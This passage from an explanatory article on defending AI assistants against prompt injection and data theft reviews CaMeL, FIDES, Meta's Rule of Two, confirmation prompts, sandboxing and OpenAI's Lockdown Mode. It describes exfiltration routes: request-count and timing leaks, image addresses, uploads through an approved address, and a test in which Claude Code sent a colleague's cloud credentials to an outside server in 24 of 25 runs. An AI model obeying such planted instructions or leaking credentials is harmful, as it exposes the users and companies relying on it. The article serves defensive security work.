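FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through the assistant's pattern of actions. If the assistant messages a supplier only when the supplier's price is too high, the supplier can infer this from receiving a message, whatever it contains. FIDES's guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network traffic. Tallam and Miller describe a similar leak in CaMeL, in which a program makes one web request for each unit of a secret number, so anyone with the website's log can find the number by counting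 the requests.

### Why a false document still gives a false summary

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES checks whether a document is true. If the quotation's extracted text contains €9 where the page shows €12, the software correctly labels the €9 as untrusted and then shows the buyer a comparison based on it. This breaks no rule, because the task is to read outside prices and show them to the buyer.

The same applies to instructions that affect only the answer. Costa and colleagues point out that an email can make the reader return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require every value in the result to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't summarise any outside document. CaMeL isn't designed to stop payments directed by a document, and Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a limit of information-flow control in general.

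For a purchasing department, this means that labels can keep the price limits from reaching a supplier but can't make the ranking honest.

### The Rule of Two

A company can apply the same reasoning without labeling every value. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties of an AI agent: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change something or communicate externally. The paper recommends that an agent have at most two of these within one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for theft but also covers damage such as a deleted file or an unwanted order.

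There are three ways to apply it to the buyer's work:

- The assistant reads the quotation and the price limits, but it can only answer the buyer.
- The assistant reads the quotation and writes to the supplier, but it has no access to internal files.
- The assistant uses internal files and places orders, but it reads nothing from outside the company.

An assistant can also change its configuration during a session if it does so in a safe order. It could search the web for information about the supplier, then permanently lose its web and mail access, and then open the price limits. The reverse order would be unsafe because the limits would still be in the assistant's context when it gained web and mail access.

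Meta supports the rule with worked examples and reports no experiment. The argument is sound for theft, since data can't leave if there is no way out, but applying it requires a complete list of the ways out. People easily overlook some, such as image addresses and domain name lookups. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in the agent's answers, so a supplier could still manipulate the ranking in the first configuration.

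### Asking the user to confirm

If a task needs all three properties, the usual safeguard is to ask the user before each risky action. This depends on people reading the requests. Claude Code users approved about 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Most of those actions were probably harmless and deserved approval, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also reports that the more requests users saw, the less attention they paid to each one.

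To reduce how often Claude Code asks users for approval, Anthropic put it in a sandbox that lets it write files in its own workspace but blocks network access by default. This cut approval requests by 84%. Anthropic later added a classifier that approves safer actions automatically. The classifier blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so Anthropic treats it as an addition to the sandbox.

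An approval gives little protection if the assistant can change the action afterwards. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) ties each approval to one exact request. In the paper's example, an agent asks to send a company approver an invoice. Before sending it, a separate program checks the recipient, the channel and the version of the invoice against the approval, and refuses if the recipient has changed. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, an older model, 0.64% of attacks succeeded against the complete system, compared with 31% against an unprotected agent. It also finished fewer ordinary tasks, 61% instead of 70%.

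A confirmation request useful to the buyer would show the full recipient address, its source and which files contributed to the message. The prompt "Allow ChatGPT to send an email?" shows none of these. Tallam and Miller propose allowing low-risk reading automatically, asking for a light confirmation of changes to the user's own files, and requiring several forms of approval for payments and outside mail. Their proposal is sensible, but they didn't test whether it keeps people attentive.

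### Closing the ways out

Blocking network access doesn't depend on anyone noticing an attack. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. One step was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Filters for injected text could hardly help, because the instruction came from the user.

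Anthropic concludes that only limits on the network and the file system would have worked. The test directly measured the model's failure, but the case for the limits is logical, because Claude can't send a file it can't open or use a connection that doesn't exist.

Anthropic sets different limits for different products. In the ordinary chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, without access to the user's computer. The first version of Claude Cowork ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with access only to the folders the user has chosen. Anthropic later moved the part that directs the work out of the virtual machine, but code still runs inside it. Administrators can restrict which folders users may choose, and a folder can be read-only or protected against deletion. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine.

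These limits failed when Cowork uploaded files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own approved address. A program in the virtual machine now rejects any request to that address that lacks the session's own access token. Anthropic says the established isolation software held up well and the component that broke was one it had written itself. A company building its own assistant should therefore prefer well-tested isolation tools and spend its review time on whatever it adds to them.

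### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a ready-made version of this approach called Lockdown Mode. It introduced the mode for business customers in February 2026 and extended it to personal and smaller business accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The mode limits ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. It also switches off agent mode and deep research, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and restricts images in answers. These restrictions should block the image-based method that Zenity Labs used to steal keys from a connected drive.

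According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the mode doesn't affect file uploads, memory, network access in Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), or whether OpenAI may train on conversations. Personal and smaller business users can turn the mode off for a single chat. OpenAI warns that even with the mode on, a malicious instruction in an uploaded file could cause an incorrect answer.

In workspaces with an administrator, the administrator chooses which connected apps and actions remain available in Lockdown Mode, which doesn't automatically disable every app. OpenAI advises against allowing untrusted apps, and against allowing actions in trusted apps if an attacker might see the results. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, although the app can still supply the data an attacker wants to steal. A purchasing department that lets its mail connector send messages would therefore leave an attacker an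 obvious way to get data out.

OpenAI publishes no attack success rates for Lockdown Mode, so the argument for it depends on its design. The design is convincing for the connections it blocks, but OpenAI says that enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques could still leak data.

### What a company can decide for itself

Customers of ChatGPT or Copilot can't add CaMeL or FIDES, which only a developer can build into an assistant, but they can control what each conversation contains. The buyer could have the assistant copy the supplier's part numbers and prices into a table, in a chat with no connectors, memory or access to the limits. An Excel formula can then compare the table with the limits. A hidden instruction could make the assistant falsify a price but not reveal a limit, because the limits are never in the chat and a formula can't carry out written instructions.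 The buyer should paste the table as plain values, since text beginning with an equals sign could become a formula.

If the comparison needs the model's judgement, for example about delivery terms, the quotation and the limits have to be in the same chat. That chat should have no web access, no connectors and no code that can reach the network. The buyer can write the reply to the supplier in a new chat containing only the points meant for the supplier. This separation follows from the conditions for theft, but nobody has tested how consistently employees would keep to it when they are busy.

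Files from outside the company need separate storage. For example, a company can keep quotations in a folder that the assistant doesn't search and let buyers upload one when they need it. Researchers have shown Copilot finding a malicious file in a user's storage without being asked for it, which is direct evidence of the risk, but how much a separate folder would reduce that risk in practice is a matter of judgement. Developers can also follow Tallam and Miller's suggestion to label every value taken from an uploaded file, so that it can't be used in an irreversible action without special permission.

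Connectors should give the assistant only the access the task requires. A read-only link to one project's folder limits a theft to that project, and an assistant without write access can't change the evaluation scores. An attacker may get past a filter by rewording the instruction, but rewording doesn't change what the connector permits. These limits work only if the connected service enforces the permissions and someone removes access when the project ends.

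Logs can help a company discover what it lost in an attack, though they won't stop one. Anthropic notes that after a successful injection, the log may show only a successful, authorised action. A useful log would therefore include which files entered the context, which tools the assistant used, the full recipient or web address, where that address came from, and who approved the action. An investigator could then see, for example, that an address in an outgoing message first appeared in a supplier's quotation.

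Not every product gives customers such a record. The virtual machine that contains Claude Cowork also keeps out the security software that companies run on their computers. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic says this isn't the same as live monitoring. Companies that need to watch every process on their machines should address this gap before they allow the product.

The logs need protection too, because they can contain confidential text and working attacks. When Anthropic's staff shared the credential-stealing prompt in Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Staff then added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent read it.
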